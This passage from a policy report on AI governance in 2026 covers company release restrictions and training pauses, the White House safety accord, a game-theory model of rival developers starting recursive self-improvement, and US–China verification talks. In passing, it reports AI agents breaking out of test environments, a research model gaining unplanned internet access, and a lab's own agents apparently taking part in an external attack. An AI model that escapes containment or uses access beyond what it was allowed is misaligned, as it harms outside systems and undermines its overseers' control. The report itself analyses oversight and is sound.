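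An emergency plan can fail because it exists only on paper. Across the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises were among the most evident gaps. A plan can also prepare for the wrong crisis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that there are still few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Writing such scenarios would take a few months, but other preparations, such as building the capacity to make medical countermeasures, take years. A government that waited for an emergency to begin them would be too late.

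### What companies and the White House tried in 2026

AI companies have already restricted the release of models and paused training, without any law that required it.

| Measure | What prompted it | Duration | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Its ability to find software flaws | From April, widened in June | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack and concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for some training; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
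| Anthropic's August pause | Apparently the breaches during its own tests | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model that gained limited internet access | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Apparently the summer's incidents | Signed on 29 September, with first deadlines on 31 December | Nobody |

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners that included large technology companies and banks. The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. A company can restrict a release quickly and with little effort, and it can always widen access later, so it makes sense to start with restricted access.

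The restriction also gave Anthropic the power to choose who could repair their systems first. Banks can afford good security teams, while a small water company may have none, and attackers can harm the public through either. A published list of priorities, drawn up with a public agency, would be fairer than a private choice. But it would take longer to agree on, and the head start over open-weight models lasts only four to seven months.

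The training pauses were limited in scope. In August, OpenAI stopped the type of training that prepares models for release, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more broadly. During that pause, teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also blocked internet access before it resumed training.

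Those agents also found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its maintainers had fixed the code in February without knowing that the flaw was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. A pause in building stronger models can therefore produce defensive work that benefits others, if the company spends the time on it.

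An 11-day pause is too short to help anyone outside the company. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows about 6% in 11 days. The company alone decided when the repairs were good enough. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so a regulator who disagreed would have been three weeks late to object.

The White House accord involves outsiders a little more. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An executive order accompanied it, and the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open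 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board is to review its compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and the incidents in the summer involved such access.

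Four months from signature to minimum standards is fast for a government, but it is one full doubling at the recent rate. The accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors, which risks capture. It might have some indirect force, because a company that lied about its compliance could get into trouble under US consumer law, which prohibits deceptive claims, but a company that openly withdrew would break no law.

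### How one developer's choice depends on another's

Anthropic's history shows how fragile a voluntary promise can be. In 2023, the company pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but nobody outside the company could have enforced the pledge. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, after 29 months. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

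The change has some logic behind it, although it is easy to criticise. If a less careful rival will build the same system anyway, a pause may give up the benefits without removing the danger. Whether that is true depends on how the risks from two developers combine, which Conitzer examines using game theory.

In his model, two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to each of them. If both start and the damage adds up, each suffers expected damage of 2r. The table shows the result for one developer, and its last row covers the case where a second start adds no damage.

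| Damage from one start | Both start | It starts alone | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adding up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4, adding up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2, adding up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2, not adding up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

With damage of 1/4, each developer does better by starting, and both end up better off than if neither had started. With 3/4, each still does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 3/2, a developer that starts hurts itself more than it benefits, so neither has a reason to start. When damage adds up, the dilemma exists only for r between 1/2 and 1.

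The last row describes a danger that the first party to start would create in full. For example, recursive self-improvement might always end in catastrophe or never do so, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn it down, so a person whose neighbour has already lit one may as well light another. But if neither has lit a candle, neither has a good reason to begin.

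Here, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Starting gives it −1/2 whatever the rival does. Holding back gives it 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if the rival starts. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of the rival starting is below one in three. If being left behind were worse by a further 1, that threshold would fall to one in five. Two developers who both want to avoid the danger could still both start because neither trusts the other to hold back.

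Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two ways of combining damage. With r at 3/2, a developer whose rival has started still gains by starting too, as long as the second start adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. So "they will do it anyway" is a reasonable argument only for dangers that largely overlap, and not for accidents that each developer could cause separately, such as a break-in by its own agents.

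The model is very simple, with two developers who decide once, at the same moment, and share the damage equally. Real companies decide repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do, which should make cooperation easier. They also move into automated research gradually, with no single point at which they decide to start. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could turn this drift into a real decision.

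Defining that line will be hard. In October, Conitzer joined a working group of people concerned about AI safety who tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Their suggestions ranged from repairing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not send probes across most of the universe. He concluded that they had imagined quite different outcomes. Nobody knows the value of r either, so the model can show which disagreements matter but can't determine whether recursive self-improvement should start.

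### Checking what a rival is doing

Even imperfect inspections can change the choice in the flammable-house case. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has secretly started. Inspectors who detect 80% of secret starts then visit and find nothing. The chance that the rival has started falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, which is low enough for the developer to hold back. If the inspectors detect only half of secret starts, the chance falls only to one in three, and the visit barely helps.

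Nobody yet knows how to reach 80%. A new data centre needs so much land and electricity that it is hard to hide. But better software could speed up research in existing ones, and from outside, chips that run automated researchers look much like chips that serve customers. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself, and the company or country being inspected would worry that the inspectors would steal what they saw. Inspections would also have to be frequent, because with a four-month doubling time, capability grows 2.8-fold between visits six months apart.

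GovAI therefore wants governments to fund verification research before they need an agreement. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found most of the 24 countries relatively weak in verification and compliance, and propose that countries coordinate their checks to compare safety commitments and track them over time. Verification research is cheap and commits nobody to a treaty. It would also make a speed limit more practical, since a limit that both sides can check doesn't simply give a rival the lead.

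The United States and China have so far agreed to talks, but not to inspections. At their September summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on what the US administration calls "super intelligence". It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

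Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. An unwritten understanding can still influence generals, but inspectors would have no written terms to check.

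In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Chip controls don't depend on trust and may delay a rival's start, but they may also push the rival to hurry or hide its work, which would make later inspection harder. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so a binding limit on both countries looks unlikely for now.

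The incident channel is the most promising part of the talks because it is cheap and neither side has to slow its AI development to use it. If an AI system from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick message could stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. This would work only if the system's home country knew what had happened, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. The two governments could run a drill with an invented incident and time how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to act on it.
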